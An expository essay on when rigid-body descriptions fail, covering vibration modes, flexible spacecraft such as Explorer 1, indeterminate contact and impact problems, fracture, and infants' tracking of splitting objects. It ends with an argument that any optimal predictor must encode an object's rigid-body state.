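d²q/dt² + 2ζω dq/dt + ω²q = F(t)/m

Here q is the displacement in that mode, ω is its angular frequency, F is the part of the load that acts on it, m is its effective mass, and ζ measures the damping. If F changes slowly, the first two terms are negligible and

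q ≈ F/(mω²)

so anyone who knows the present load can work out the present bend. The stiffness mω² is a parameter. When the ruler twangs, the load has gone but q keeps changing. Its next value depends on the present displacement and velocity, which are two new numbers in the state. At the moment the ruler passes through its resting shape it looks exactly like a ruler at rest, and only its velocity distinguishes them.

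A slow load bends the body in every mode, but the slow modes respond most because a mode's response to a given force is proportional to 1/ω². The slowest mode accounts for 97 per cent of the sag at the ruler's tip. The other modes supply the rest, and because they also follow the load, they affect the stiffness without adding any variables.

Damping determines how long a vibration stays part of an object's state. According to Likins, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory measured damping ratios (ζ) between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the main vibrations of their spacecraft. At 0.5 per cent a vibration takes about 150 cycles to shrink to a hundredth of its initial amplitude, and at 5 per cent it takes about 15.

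The load does not always determine the shape, even when everything happens slowly. The same 30-centimetre ruler, stood on end and pressed from above, stays straight until the force reaches about 6 newtons. Above that, it bows to the left or to the right. Both shapes balance the same force, so the forecaster needs one piece of information besides the load, which is the direction of the bow.

### Rope and cloth

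The number of modes below a given frequency grows as the cube of that frequency in a solid block, as its square in a stretched sheet and in proportion to it in a stretched rope. All three results follow from the same counting argument, applied to points in a ball for the block, a disc for the sheet and a line for the rope.

A rope 10 metres long that weighs 100 grams per metre, under a tension of 100 newtons, carries waves at about 32 metres per second, and its slowest vibration has a frequency of 1.6 hertz. It has 12 modes of vibration below 10 hertz, six in each of the two sideways directions, and 126 below 100 hertz. A square metre of cloth that weighs 200 grams, held by its edges under a tension of 5 newtons per metre, has 8 modes below 10 hertz and about 1,200 below 100 hertz.

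Slackening the rope and the cloth gives each more modes below a given frequency. If the tension falls to a hundredth, waves travel at a tenth of the speed, so the rope has ten times as many of these modes and the cloth has a hundred times as many. This is why a taut rope running over a pulley can have the short summary that Wentworth expected, while the same rope thrown across a room does not. As long as the rope over the pulley stays taut and its vibrations are small, the distance it has moved and its speed are enough to predict the motion of both ends.

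A completely slack rope has no fixed shape to vibrate about, so we count points along it instead of modes. If we use 500 points, one every 2 centimetres, they have 1,500 coordinates. The rope barely stretches, so the 499 distances between neighbouring points are nearly constant, which leaves 1,001 degrees of freedom. A square of cloth with 50 rows of 50 points has 7,500 coordinates. Its threads fix 4,900 distances but can pivot where they cross, so it has at least 2,600 degrees of freedom, compared with six for a stiff board of the same size. Cloth with finer creases would need more points, and thick cloth that only makes wide folds would need fewer.

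Cloth, like the ruler pressed from above, can come to rest in different shapes under the same load. A napkin dropped on a table can settle under gravity with its folds arranged in many ways, so its state must include the folds even when nothing is moving.

### How many ways a protein moves

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and it folds into a compact shape but never stops moving. Because it is soft, researchers cannot count its joints to find how many variables it needs, but they can estimate the number from simulations of its motion. In *MDIntrinsicDimension*, Cazzaniga and Giorgino (2026) estimate the intrinsic dimension of two small proteins, a 35-residue fragment of villin and a 39-residue part of a ribosomal protein called NTL9. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables that could describe the shapes the molecule passes through.

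For each protein they took six stretches of simulation, three with the protein folded and three with it unfolded. Each stretch lasted 200 billionths of a second and contained 2,000 snapshots. They removed the rigid motion by describing every snapshot with quantities that stay the same when the whole molecule moves or turns, such as distances between atoms and twist angles along the backbone.

Their preferred method uses the distances from each snapshot to the two most similar to it. In a space of many dimensions, there is much more room slightly farther out, so the second-nearest neighbour tends to be only a little farther away than the nearest. If r₁ and r₂ are the two distances, ln(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d in d dimensions, so the typical ratio r₂/r₁ is about 1.65 in two dimensions and about 1.1 in ten.

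The folded protein usually had the higher dimension, even though an unfolded chain seems freer. Cazzaniga and Giorgino explain that an extended chain spends most of its time on a few large, soft movements, such as stretching out and contracting, while a compact one makes many small movements in different directions. When they measured the twist angles of the side chains instead of the backbone, the unfolded protein had the higher dimension. During one unfolded stretch, NTL9's dimension rose for about 20 billionths of a second while its shape stayed far from the folded one. The protein had briefly formed a different compact structure made of three helices.

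These results support the claim that flexible bodies need more variables than pose, but they do not give a firm number. Cazzaniga and Giorgino call the estimation "arguably ill-defined", and different methods give very different values for the same motion. One method put the unfolded villin above 35 dimensions. The measure also leaves out velocities, so it does not show that any set of variables predicts its own future. It gives small motions the same weight as large ones, so a forecaster who could tolerate small errors might need fewer variables for the folded protein than for the unfolded one, even though the folded protein has the higher dimension.

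### Which way a bent body faces

Once we choose a reference position for an ideal rigid body, its orientation has only one meaning. For a bent body, that choice still leaves the orientation ambiguous, because we can turn the rotation A in rᵢ = R + A(bᵢ + uᵢ) slightly and adjust the displacements uᵢ to compensate, without moving any atom. Littlejohn and Reinsch (1997), in *Gauge fields in the separation of rotations and internal motions*, treat the choice of axes as an arbitrary convention that no physical result can depend on.

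One convention uses the principal axes of the present shape, which make its inertia matrix diagonal. Another uses the best-fit frame, found by rotating the reference shape until the sum of the squared distances between matching points is smallest. A third uses the condition already applied to the vibrating solid, Σ mᵢ bᵢ × uᵢ = 0, which the physicist Carl Eckart introduced for molecules in 1935. The Eckart frame is also the best-fit frame if each point is weighted by its mass, because rotating the fitted shape by a small angle changes the weighted sum of squares in proportion to Σ mᵢ bᵢ × uᵢ, which must be zero at the minimum. Software that tracks paint marks with a camera usually gives every mark the same weight, and then the two frames differ.

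A flat plate shows by how much. Suppose a slight shear moves the point (x, y) to (x + sy, y + sx), where s is small. Let M_x be the sum of mx² over the plate and M_y the sum of my². For small s the angles through which the two sets of axes turn are

principal axes: s (M_x + M_y)/(M_x − M_y)

Eckart axes: s (M_x − M_y)/(M_x + M_y)

If the plate is twice as long as it is wide, M_x is four times M_y, and the angles are 1.67s and 0.6s, where s is the strain. A best fit to paint marks spread equally far in both directions gives zero. With a strain of one part in a thousand, the three answers are 0.095, 0.034 and 0 degrees. In general, the answers differ, in radians, by about as much as the strain. For a steel tool with a strain of 10⁻⁷, they differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree, so the choice of convention makes no practical difference.

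Principal axes are the exception, because they become very sensitive to strain when two moments of inertia are nearly equal and M_x − M_y is close to zero. If the sides of the plate differ by 1 per cent, the same strain of one part in a thousand turns the axes by nearly 6 degrees. In a perfectly square plate, any shear of this kind, however small, turns them by 45 degrees. *Eckart frame Hamiltonians in the three-body problem* (2012) gives special attention to molecules with two equal moments.

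For nearly rigid bodies, the Eckart frame also keeps rotation and vibration almost independent. The angular momentum of the vibrations, measured in the moving axes, is the sum of mᵢ(bᵢ + uᵢ) × duᵢ/dt. Eckart's condition removes the part that contains bᵢ, leaving the sum of mᵢuᵢ × duᵢ/dt, where both uᵢ and duᵢ/dt are small. *Rotating frames and gauge invariance in two-dimensional many-body quantum systems* points out that writing the same motion in principal axes hides this near-independence.

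Conventions for choosing a falling cat's axes can disagree by a large angle, and no choice of axes completely separates turning from changing shape. *Centers of Mass and Rotational Kinematics for the Relativistic N-Body Problem* concludes that such a system has no global definition of vibration. Two programs could therefore give different orientations for the same cat and both predict its landing correctly. Converting one orientation into the other would also require the cat's shape, whereas a stone's orientation could be converted with a single fixed rotation.

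### Explorer 1

Explorer 1, the first American satellite, showed that even tiny bends can completely change a body's motion. It was a thin cylinder about 15 centimetres across and, according to NASA, 205 centimetres long, including the burnt-out rocket motor that stayed attached. Four flexible wire antennas stuck out from its sides, and the satellite's spin kept them extended. Gruntman (2004), in *Explorer 1*, describes the launch from Cape Canaveral on 31 January 1958. Electric motors had set the upper stages spinning before take-off, partly to even out differences in thrust between the rockets, and the satellite was designed to spin about its long axis at 750 turns a minute.

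An ideal rigid body can spin stably about the axis with the largest or smallest moment of inertia, but not about the intermediate one. The long axis of a thin cylinder has the smallest moment, so a rigid Explorer 1 would have kept spinning about it. According to Likins, JPL staff found on 1 February that the satellite had departed from its steady spin. Eight to ten days later it was close to a flat spin, turning end over end.

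As long as the satellite spun exactly about its long axis, each antenna had a constant bend and lost no energy. But any real spin is slightly off. The long axis then traces out a cone, the acceleration at the base of each antenna rises and falls, and the wire flexes back and forth. Friction inside the wire turns some of that motion into heat. As with the flexing brick, the angular momentum L stayed fixed while the energy, E = L²/2I for a steady spin, fell, so the satellite moved towards spinning about an axis with a larger moment of inertia I. Suppose the moment about a crosswise axis is ten times the moment about the long axis. The energy when the long axis makes an angle θ with the direction of L is then

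E = E₀ (1 − 0.9 sin²θ)

where E₀ is the starting energy. The satellite has lost about 3 per cent of its kinetic energy when θ reaches 10 degrees, 45 per cent at 45 degrees, and 90 per cent in a flat spin, when it turns at 75 revolutions a minute. Explorer 1 was more extreme than this. A uniform cylinder of its dimensions would have moments in a ratio of about 120 to 1, so a flat spin would leave it with less than 1 per cent of its kinetic energy and turning only about six times a minute. The antennas would reduce that ratio somewhat.

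The antennas mostly bent slowly, each wire following the changing acceleration. But the wires lagged slightly behind, and this lag caused them to lose energy. A forecaster using the Newton–Euler equations would have predicted the satellite's motion almost exactly over a few turns, but would have predicted the wrong spin axis after ten days.

Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford University, had foreseen the effect. While tracking the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1, he worked out how energy loss would alter a satellite's spin, and he included the result in notes for his students. He got the idea from rotating galaxies, which flatten into discs because their gas clouds lose energy when they collide but keep their angular momentum. According to the University of Houston, he called engineers about Explorer 1. He and O. K. Garriott then published the rule in *Nature*. Likins was surprised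 to find no earlier statement of it, although Lord Kelvin had used the same reasoning for rotating masses of fluid in the nineteenth century.

Likins compares three ways to predict such motion. The simplest, the energy-sink model, keeps the equations for a rigid body but lowers the energy a little after each cycle. It is inconsistent, because it changes the motion without applying any force, but it works well if the loss per cycle is small and the engineer can estimate it. It adds a parameter for the rate of energy loss but no state variables. The second method gives each moving part its own equations, which is practical only if the engineer knows where energy is lost, as with a purpose-built damper. The third adds an equation for each important mode, using damping measured in ground tests. Likins recommends it for ordinary spacecraft, which lose energy in joints, cables and fuel tanks that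 nobody can model one by one.

The rule that a flexible body ends up spinning about its axis of largest moment is well supported but, as Likins admits, not strictly proved. The usual argument assumes that any steady spin must be about a principal axis and that the energy stored in bending is negligible. He describes two idealized bodies, with rigid parts that can move only in restricted ways, that lose energy when disturbed but still spin stably about the axis of smallest moment. Outside forces also turned Explorer 1's angular momentum by as much as 10 degrees a day, so its path from one spin to the other was more complicated than the energy argument alone would predict.

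## Contact, impact and breaking

Explorer 1's antennas took days to change its spin, but when two hard bodies touch, a gap or deformation of a few micrometres can change the outcome within a millisecond. The Newton–Euler equations still hold during the contact, but they take the outside forces as an input, and the contact force depends on how the material deforms there. The rigid description leaves out this deformation, so it sometimes allows a range of outcomes and occasionally allows none.

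### Four legs and three equations

A square table of weight W stands on a level floor, with its centre of mass above the middle. Let N₁ to N₄ be the upward forces on its legs, numbered around the square. The table stays still if the vertical forces balance and there is no net torque about either of two horizontal axes:

N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ = W

N₁ + N₂ = N₃ + N₄

N₂ + N₃ = N₁ + N₄

These are three equations for four unknowns, and their solutions form a family with one free number t:

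N₁ = N₃ = W/4 + t

N₂ = N₄ = W/4 − t

The floor can push but not pull, so t lies between −W/4 and W/4. Rigid-body mechanics cannot narrow this range further. Sideways friction leaves even more undetermined, because the four feet then have twelve unknown force components and a rigid body supplies only six equations.

Euler posed this problem in 1773 and suggested imagining the table on soft ground, where each foot sinks in proportion to the force on it. Springy legs have the same effect. If each leg has stiffness k, it shortens by Nᵢ/k. A rigid top keeps its four corners in one plane, so the heights of corners 1 and 3 must have the same sum as those of corners 2 and 4. This is the missing fourth equation. If leg 1 is shorter than the others by δ, it gives

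t = −kδ/4

A 20-kilogram table weighs about 200 newtons. Wooden legs 70 centimetres long and 4 centimetres square each have a stiffness of about 2.3 × 10⁷ newtons per metre. If leg 1 is too short by W/k, or about 9 micrometres (a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper), then legs 1 and 3 carry nothing and the other two each carry half the weight. A real tabletop also twists a little, so a table can tolerate larger differences in leg length.

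The stiffer a table's legs, the smaller the difference in length needed to take the load off one of them. If the legs are perfectly rigid, shortening one by any amount, however small, makes its load jump from a quarter of the weight to zero. Higham, in *Wobbly Tables*, uses this as an example of an ill-posed problem because of that jump.

The fourth equation also depends on which part of the table deforms most. Suppose a box sits on a light table, halfway between the middle and leg 1. With a rigid top on springy legs, legs 1 to 4 carry 1/2, 1/4, 0 and 1/4 of the box's weight. With a thin, uniform top that bends on incompressible legs, they carry 9/16, 3/16, 1/16 and 3/16. Both sets satisfy the three equations of balance. The second set follows a rule that Mariano Fontana proposed in 1798, in which each leg's share is proportional to the area of the rectangle between the load and the opposite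 corner.

Engineers have to allow for the whole range of possible loads. Serban (2013), in *Design Calculations & Real Behaviour (Hambly's Paradox)*, discusses Edmund Hambly's puzzle about a man weighing 600 newtons who sits on a stool. If the stool has three legs, each carries 200 newtons. If it has four, each carries 150 newtons when they share the load equally, but two of them may have to carry 300 newtons each. The four-legged stool therefore needs stronger legs than the three-legged one.

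While the table stands still, the value of t doesn't affect its motion, so a forecaster can ignore the problem. But t matters when someone drags the table. Suppose leg 1 has a rubber tip with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the other legs have bare wooden ends with a coefficient of 0.2. Dragging the 200-newton table without letting it turn takes 40 newtons if leg 1 carries nothing and 100 newtons if it carries half the weight, even though the pose, the velocities and the ten inertial parameters are the same in both cases.

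### Painlevé's paradox

With enough friction, even a single point of contact can leave the equations without a unique answer. The mathematician Paul Painlevé drew attention to this in 1895. A simple example is a uniform rod that slides with one end on the floor, leaning so that the lower tip leads and the rest of the rod trails behind. If the floor pushes up on the tip with a force N, the tip's upward acceleration is

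a = b + pN

where b is the acceleration the tip would have with no contact force. For a rod of mass m at an angle θ to the floor, with friction coefficient μ,

p = [1 + 3 cos θ (cos θ − μ sin θ)] / m

The floor can only push (N ≥ 0), the tip can't sink into it (a ≥ 0), and the push is zero if the tip is lifting off (N = 0 if a > 0).

If p is positive, there is exactly one solution. When b is negative, the floor pushes with N = −b/p, and when b is positive, the tip lifts off. But friction also turns the rod in a way that drives its tip into the floor, and for large μ this effect outweighs the upward push and makes p negative. If b is then negative, no permitted value of N works. If b is positive, two values work, N = 0 and N = −b/p.

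For a uniform rod this requires a friction coefficient above 4/3, which is unusual, though bodies with more of their mass near the centre need less. When there is no rigid solution, we can model the floor as a very stiff spring. The tip then sinks in slightly, the contact force grows exponentially, and friction stops the tip almost at once. In the rigid limit, this becomes a sudden jump in velocity without a collision. David Stewart proved in 1998 that solutions exist for a broad class of rigid-body problems with friction if the equations allow such jumps.

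### One ball strikes two

Three equal balls lie on a line. The second and third touch each other and are at rest, and the first arrives at speed v. Let a, b and c be their velocities afterwards. If no energy is lost to heat or vibration, then

a + b + c = v

a² + b² + c² = v²

The equations are again too few to determine the outcome, since both (0, 0, v) and (−v/3, 2v/3, 2v/3) satisfy them. In the first solution, familiar from Newton's cradle, only the last ball moves off. In the second, the first ball bounces back and the other two leave together. A continuous range of other solutions in which no ball passes through another lies between these two.

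To choose among them, we can put a spring at each contact that pushes when the balls squeeze it but never pulls. Two identical springs give velocities of about −0.13v, 0.15v and 0.98v, which match neither of the two simple answers. Making both springs a thousand times stiffer shortens the collision but leaves these velocities unchanged. Changing the ratio of their stiffnesses does alter the velocities. If the second contact is much stiffer than the first, balls 2 and 3 behave like one ball of twice the mass, and ball 1 bounces back at v/3. If the second contact is much softer, ball 1 finishes hitting ball 2 before much force reaches ball 3, and ball 3 ends up with all the speed.

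| Situation | First body | Second body | Third body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, second contact much stiffer | −0.33v | 0.67v | 0.67v |
| Balls, equal linear springs | −0.13v | 0.15v | 0.98v |
| Balls, second contact much softer | 0 | 0 | v |
| Balls with a wide enough gap between the second and third | 0 | 0 | v |
| Equal elastic rods with flat ends | 0 | 0 | v |

Even a very small gap between the second and third balls is enough to make the two collisions happen one after the other. When a steel ball 2.5 centimetres across hits another at 1 metre per second, Heinrich Hertz's theory of elastic contact gives a collision lasting just under 80 microseconds, with the balls squeezed together by at most 26 micrometres. The second ball moves about 40 micrometres in that time, so any wider gap keeps the collisions separate. With the rods, a compression wave determines the outcome. It passes from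 the first rod through the second and into the third, and leaves the first two at rest.

Acary and Taha (2005) treat a chain of balls as the most basic problem of this kind and supply the missing equation in the form of a ratio between the impulses at different contacts. An impulse is a force added up over the time it acts, and it equals the momentum transferred. If the second contact transmits κ times the impulse of the first, the first ball loses a momentum of

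mv / (1 − κ + κ²)

where m is the mass of a ball, and the other two velocities follow. A κ of 1 gives (0, 0, v), a κ of 1/2 gives (−v/3, 2v/3, 2v/3), and the equal springs correspond to about 0.87. The law then gives one outcome that respects the energy balance and never lets bodies overlap. But someone still has to find κ by experiment or from a model of the contacts.

### When the order of impacts matters

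Geometry helps explain why such collisions are difficult. *Variational Solutions to Simultaneous Collisions Between Multiple Rigid Bodies* represents the positions of all the bodies as one point in a many-dimensional space. The condition that two bodies can't overlap is a wall in that space, and when two collisions happen at once, the point hits the corner where two walls meet. A point that hits a flat wall bounces in a definite direction, but a corner has no single perpendicular, and a slight shift in the point's approach can change which wall it hits first.

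When three equal balls collide elastically on a line, the order of the collisions doesn't affect the final velocities, because each separate collision swaps two velocities. The order does matter if the middle ball has three times the mass of the others. Suppose it is at rest and the others approach from both sides at speed v. If they hit it at the same moment, both bounce back at v and the heavy ball stays where it is. If the left ball arrives early enough to finish its collision first, the final velocities from left to right are −0.5v, −0.25v and 1.25v. If the right ball does, they are −1.25v, 0.25v and 0.5v. At 1 metre per second, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the starting positions is enough to separate the collisions.

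Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, show that this problem is common in robotics. In one example, a mobile phone falls flat onto the ground and touches at two corners. It may come to rest. But if the left corner hits first and friction holds it, the phone turns, strikes with its right corner and pivots about that corner while the left one lifts off. If the right corner hits first, the motion is mirrored. In another example, a box sliding along the floor on one corner hits a wall. It either stops or rebounds while still sliding on the floor, depending on whether the impacts at the wall and the floor occur together or in sequence.

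Robot simulators usually return a single outcome anyway. According to Halm and Posa, some choose it by a rule such as maximum energy loss or symmetry, and others return whichever solution the numerical method happens to find. One widely used method from 1997 can only bring the phone to rest. A robot that learned a movement in such a simulator may rely on an outcome that rarely happens in reality.

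Halm and Posa instead compute a set of possible outcomes. They start from a method that Edward Routh published in the nineteenth century for a single impact:

1. Increase the upward impulse at the contact little by little.
2. At each step, add the friction that the current sliding direction requires.
3. Stop when the two surfaces are no longer approaching each other.

For several impacts, they let the impulses at different contacts grow at any relative rates, which covers every order and degree of overlap. They prove that the process always ends and that random sampling can approximate the full set of final velocities to any chosen accuracy. The phone may pivot to one side or the other with nothing in between, so an average with a margin of error would not adequately describe the possible outcomes.

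The model assumes that the bodies don't bounce, and some of the outcomes in the set may never occur in practice. The twelve numbers of the rigid-body state, together with the outside forces, determine a single future up to the impact but only a range of futures after it. Predicting which one will occur takes measurements finer than most robots can make.

### The coefficient of restitution

Most models of impact replace everything that happens inside the colliding bodies with one number, the coefficient of restitution:

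e = (speed at which the bodies separate) / (speed at which they approach)

If e is 1, the bodies separate as fast as they met, and if e is 0, they stay together. A ball with e = 0.9 that falls from a height of 1 metre onto a hard floor bounces back to 81 centimetres. When one ball hits an equal ball at rest, the pair loses a fraction (1 − e²)/2 of its kinetic energy.

The coefficient of restitution, e, depends on the dimensions of both colliding bodies, so an engineer cannot measure it once and look it up afterwards like a mass. Suppose a 10-centimetre steel bar moving lengthwise at speed v hits the end of a 20-centimetre steel bar of the same cross-section at rest. Compression waves run from the point of impact into both bars. The wave in the short bar reflects from its far end and returns after 40 microseconds, leaving the short bar at rest. The long bar has all the momentum and twice the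 mass, so it moves off at an average speed of v/2, and e is 0.5. Half of the original kinetic energy has gone into vibrations of the long bar, with no yielding or heating. If both bars had been 10 centimetres long, e would have been 1 with the same steel. For flat-ended elastic bars of one material, e is the shorter length divided by the longer.

In 1998, Anindya Chatterjee and Andy Ruina distinguished two senses in which a colliding body can be rigid. In the strong sense, the deformation stays close to the point of contact, and the rest of the body moves as a rigid body at every instant of the collision. In the weak sense, the whole body may deform, but it moves so little during the collision that the rigid-body equations correctly relate the total impulse to the change in velocity. Two colliding steel balls are nearly rigid in the strong sense, because sound crosses a 2.5-centimetre ball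 many times during the contact. The two bars are rigid only in the weak sense. Routh's method requires rigidity in the strong sense because it follows the velocity through the collision.

A fixed e also has limits because the coefficient can change with the angle and speed of impact. In 1996, Dan Stoianovici and Yildirim Hurmuzlu dropped steel bars onto a massive block and found that e depended heavily on the angle at which a bar landed. A slanting bar vibrated and could strike the block several times during what looked like one bounce. When a metal ball hits hard enough to leave a permanent dent, theory predicts that e falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the speed, so an impact sixteen times as fast has about half the coefficient.

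A single measured value is still good enough for many purposes, such as predicting how high a particular ball will bounce from a particular floor, because the speeds and angles of those bounces are similar to those in the measurement. When objects touch at several points with friction, even the form of the collision law is uncertain. Chatterjee and Ruina knew of no reason to prefer the predictions of the equations most common in simulators over those of any other collision law. Halm and Posa cite several studies in which no available model reproduced the observed behaviour.

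### Switching between descriptions

In each of these cases the remedy was to stop treating the body as rigid and look at how its material deforms. The philosopher Mark Wilson regards such switches as typical of classical mechanics, which uses three basic kinds of object: the point mass, the rigid body and the continuous material that can bend and flow. He describes the practice of mechanics as a patchwork of separate descriptions, which he calls a theory façade. Each description is reliable over a limited range, and physicists move to another when it fails. Textbooks often give the impression that all three kinds of object belong to one theory with a single foundation.

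Billiard balls are one of his standard examples. An elementary treatment uses rigid balls, conservation of momentum and a coefficient of restitution. To explain the coefficient, a physicist has to treat the balls as elastic solids that flatten against each other. If the blow is violent enough to leave a dent or send a shock wave through the material, elasticity theory also fails, and the physicist needs plastic flow, heat and eventually molecules.

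A simulation of every atom in the table, the floor and the phone would probably have no missing equations, so one could object that switching between descriptions is only a convenience. But nobody could measure the starting positions of all those atoms, and Wilson is concerned with descriptions that people can calculate with. His account also fits the examples above, in which the forecaster seldom has to give up the rigid description for good. The rigid description applies until contact, a different description covers the next few microseconds or supplies one extra equation, and then the rigid equations apply again with new velocities.

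### Cracks

Predicting when an object will break requires a criterion beyond ordinary elasticity. Elasticity theory gives an infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack, however lightly the material is pulled. Taken literally, this would mean that any cracked object breaks at the slightest touch. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain, avoided this problem in 1921 by comparing energies instead of stresses.

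Consider a plate under a stress σ with a crack of length 2a running through it at right angles to the pull. The crack lets the material on either side relax, which releases elastic energy in proportion to a². Opening the crack also creates new surface, which costs an energy γ per unit area, in proportion to a. For each unit of thickness, the total change is

ΔU(a) = 4aγ − πa²σ²/E

where E is Young's modulus. As with the relaxed regions in Sausset and colleagues' theory of creep, the cost dominates when a is small and the release dominates when a is large. The crack grows by itself once making it longer lowers the total energy, which happens at a stress of

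σ = √(2Eγ/(πa))

For glass, E is about 70 billion pascals and γ is about 1 joule per square metre. A flaw with a = 1 micrometre then gives a breaking stress of about 210 million pascals (MPa), and a flaw of 100 micrometres gives about 21 MPa. These stresses are somewhat low, because measured fracture energies for window glass are nearer 4 joules per square metre, which doubles both. The tenfold ratio between them doesn't depend on γ. In metals, most of the energy goes into plastic flow around the crack tip, which makes the effective γ thousands of times larger. This is why a scratched steel bar rarely snaps.

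Griffith tested glass fibres to see how strong the material could be. Fibres a millimetre thick broke at about 170 MPa, while fresh ones about 3 micrometres thick reached about 3,400 MPa. He attributed the difference to flaws in the glass, since a very thin fibre has no room for a large one.

A flaw of this kind has almost no effect on how an object flies. A scratch in a drinking glass that is 100 micrometres deep, 10 micrometres wide and a millimetre long removes 2.5 millionths of a gram of material, or about one hundred-millionth of the glass's mass. No practical measurement of the glass's motion through the air would reveal the scratch, but it can determine whether the glass survives a knock against a tap.

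The flaw can also determine where the break starts. A crack begins to grow where σ√a first reaches a critical value, about 211 in units of MPa times the square root of micrometres if γ is 1, so a shorter crack under higher stress can grow before a longer one. Suppose a bent glass rod has a 100-micrometre flaw where the stress is 15 MPa and a 40-micrometre flaw where it is 30 MPa. The values of σ√a are 150 and 190, so the rod holds. If the load rises by about 11 per cent, the rod breaks at the shorter flaw.

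The moment of failure can also depend on the history of the flaw. Moisture in the air slowly lengthens cracks in glass under stress, even when the stress is below Griffith's value. A glass shelf can therefore hold the same books for months and then break without being disturbed. To predict the break, a forecaster would have to include the crack's length as a slowly changing variable, even though the shelf has not moved.

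### After the break

If a body breaks into k rigid pieces, the state grows from 12 numbers to 12k. The pieces have 10k inertial parameters, but only 10(k − 1) of these are new, because each of the ten parameters, summed over the pieces, must equal its value for the whole body if we measure them all from the same point and along the same axes. Each piece also has a new shape. A drinking glass that breaks into 50 pieces has a state of 600 numbers, 490 new inertial parameters, and 50 new shapes that nobody could have determined from the unbroken glass.

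The old state still helps predict the new one, because if the break is quick and releases little energy, each piece starts with the velocity its material already had. Suppose a uniform rod 40 centimetres long, turning end over end twice a second in empty space, snaps in the middle. The centre of each half was moving at 1.26 metres per second around the centre of the rod, so the halves fly off in opposite directions at that speed, each still turning twice a second. Total momentum and angular momentum don't change. Anyone who knows the old twelve numbers and the place and moment of the break can compute all 24 new ones. But the flaw determined the place and moment, and neither was part of the rigid-body state.

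Other kinds of damage change an object's shape without changing the number of pieces. When one surface slides on another, an engineer's rule from the 1950s, Archard's law, gives the volume of material worn away as

V = K F s / H

where F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s is the sliding distance, H is the hardness of the softer material and K is a measured constant. For a steel block with a face of one square centimetre, pressed down with 100 newtons and dragged for a kilometre, a K of 10⁻⁴ gives a loss of 5 cubic millimetres, or 50 micrometres off the face. Wear can thus turn a well-fitting part into a loose one over weeks, while shape remains a parameter for any single turn of the machine.

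Permanent bending is faster. A strip of thickness d bent to a radius r stretches by a fraction d/2r at its outer surface. A soft steel wire one millimetre thick yields at a strain of about 0.125 per cent, so it stays partly bent if curved to a radius below 40 centimetres. The half-millimetre ruler from the earlier examples, if made of spring steel that yields at 0.5 per cent, springs back from any radius above 5 centimetres. Once the bending stops, the wire is as rigid as before, but its shape and moments of inertia have changed. The forecaster can return to twelve numbers after measuring the new shape and moments of inertia. The final load is not enough to calculate them, because the shape depends on the wire's largest past bends and their order.

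### Infants and objects that split

Any predictor that keeps a separate record for each object has a practical problem when one object becomes two. Psychologists have studied how infants handle this problem. Rips and Hespos (2015) describe psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's two principles for how people divide a scene into objects. Under the cohesion principle, a path of surface points connects any two points on the same object. Under the boundedness principle, any two points connected by such a path belong to the same object. Rips and Hespos note exceptions to both, since two people shaking hands remain two people, and a two-piece bathing suit counts as one object although its parts don't touch.

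Infants seem to rely on cohesion to keep track of things. Huntley-Fenner and two colleagues (2002) found that infants could track rigid, cohesive objects but not portions of sand. Unlike a solid object, sand changes shape as it moves and can merge with other sand.

Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues (2008), in *Cohesion as a constraint on object persistence in infancy*, tested the smallest possible failure of cohesion, one object splitting in two. Three of them had already shown that such a split disrupts adults' tracking of moving shapes on a screen. For infants they used a task from *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More* (2002), in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched someone put crackers one at a time into two containers and could then crawl to either one. The infants chose the larger amount with 1 and 2 crackers and with 2 and 3, but failed with 3 and 4, 2 and 4, and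 3 and 6. This suggests that they kept a record of each cracker and could keep no more than three records per container.

Cheries and colleagues also tested infants of 10 and 12 months. When the crackers stayed whole, the infants usually crawled to the container with more. When the experimenter broke one of the crackers in half before putting it in, the infants no longer preferred the larger amount. Control conditions ruled out the total amount of cracker and the extra hand movements as explanations. The infants had watched the whole event, and they can ordinarily track numbers this small.

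This would be expected if an infant opens one record for each cohesive body and cannot reliably turn one record into two. But the task measures which container an infant prefers, so it tests memory for the amount and not for the position or orientation of the pieces. *The foundations of object permanence* (Cacchione, 2013), however, reports four more favourable experiments, in which infants of 8 to 12 months followed where an object went after it broke into two or more parts, though they may have lost information about its size or quantity. The two sets of results are compatible if a split mainly damages an infant's estimate of amount, which the infant needs to choose between containers of crackers.

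## Must any predictor track position and orientation?

Infants seem to keep one record for each cohesive object, but that could be a peculiarity of human brains. A more general argument starts from prediction itself and would apply to an infant, a crow or a computer program. It has three premises:

1. At the resolution and over the time span of interest, the rigid-body state and the parameters are enough for the best possible forecast.
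2. Different rigid-body states lead to different forecasts.
3. The predictor makes the best possible forecast.

The predictor's internal state therefore determines the rigid-body state, which means the rigid-body state can be recovered from it. Recoverability is the weakest of the three senses in which a predictor can have a variable.

### A short proof

Let h be a history, everything the predictor has observed so far, and let P(F | h) be the probability distribution over future observations F given h. Let x(h) be the object's rigid-body state at the end of h, together with any parameters that differ between objects. We assume for now that the observations determine x(h). Suppose two histories, h and h′, leave the predictor in the same internal state.

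- The predictor computes its forecasts from its internal state, so it makes the same forecast after both.
- By premise 3 that forecast is the best possible in both cases, so P(F | h) = P(F | h′).
- By premise 1 the best forecast depends only on x, so P(F | x(h)) = P(F | x(h′)).
- By premise 2 this is possible only if x(h) = x(h′).

Each internal state therefore corresponds to exactly one rigid-body state, and an outsider could in principle write a table that converts one into the other.

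Statisticians call a summary of data a sufficient statistic if it loses nothing relevant to the quantity they want to predict. A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it. The rigid-body state is sufficient by premise 1 and minimal by premise 2. The predictor's internal state is also sufficient, by premise 3, so it must determine the rigid-body state.

Real observations leave some doubt about the object's state, so the best forecast depends on how likely each possible state is. If the errors follow a bell curve, summarizing these probabilities for twelve variables takes 12 averages and 78 variances and covariances, or 90 numbers. The proof still works, but the predictor's internal state now determines these 90 numbers rather than the object's true state. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar hammer also has to estimate its parameters, such as its balance,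 and those estimates become part of the summary.

### Causal states

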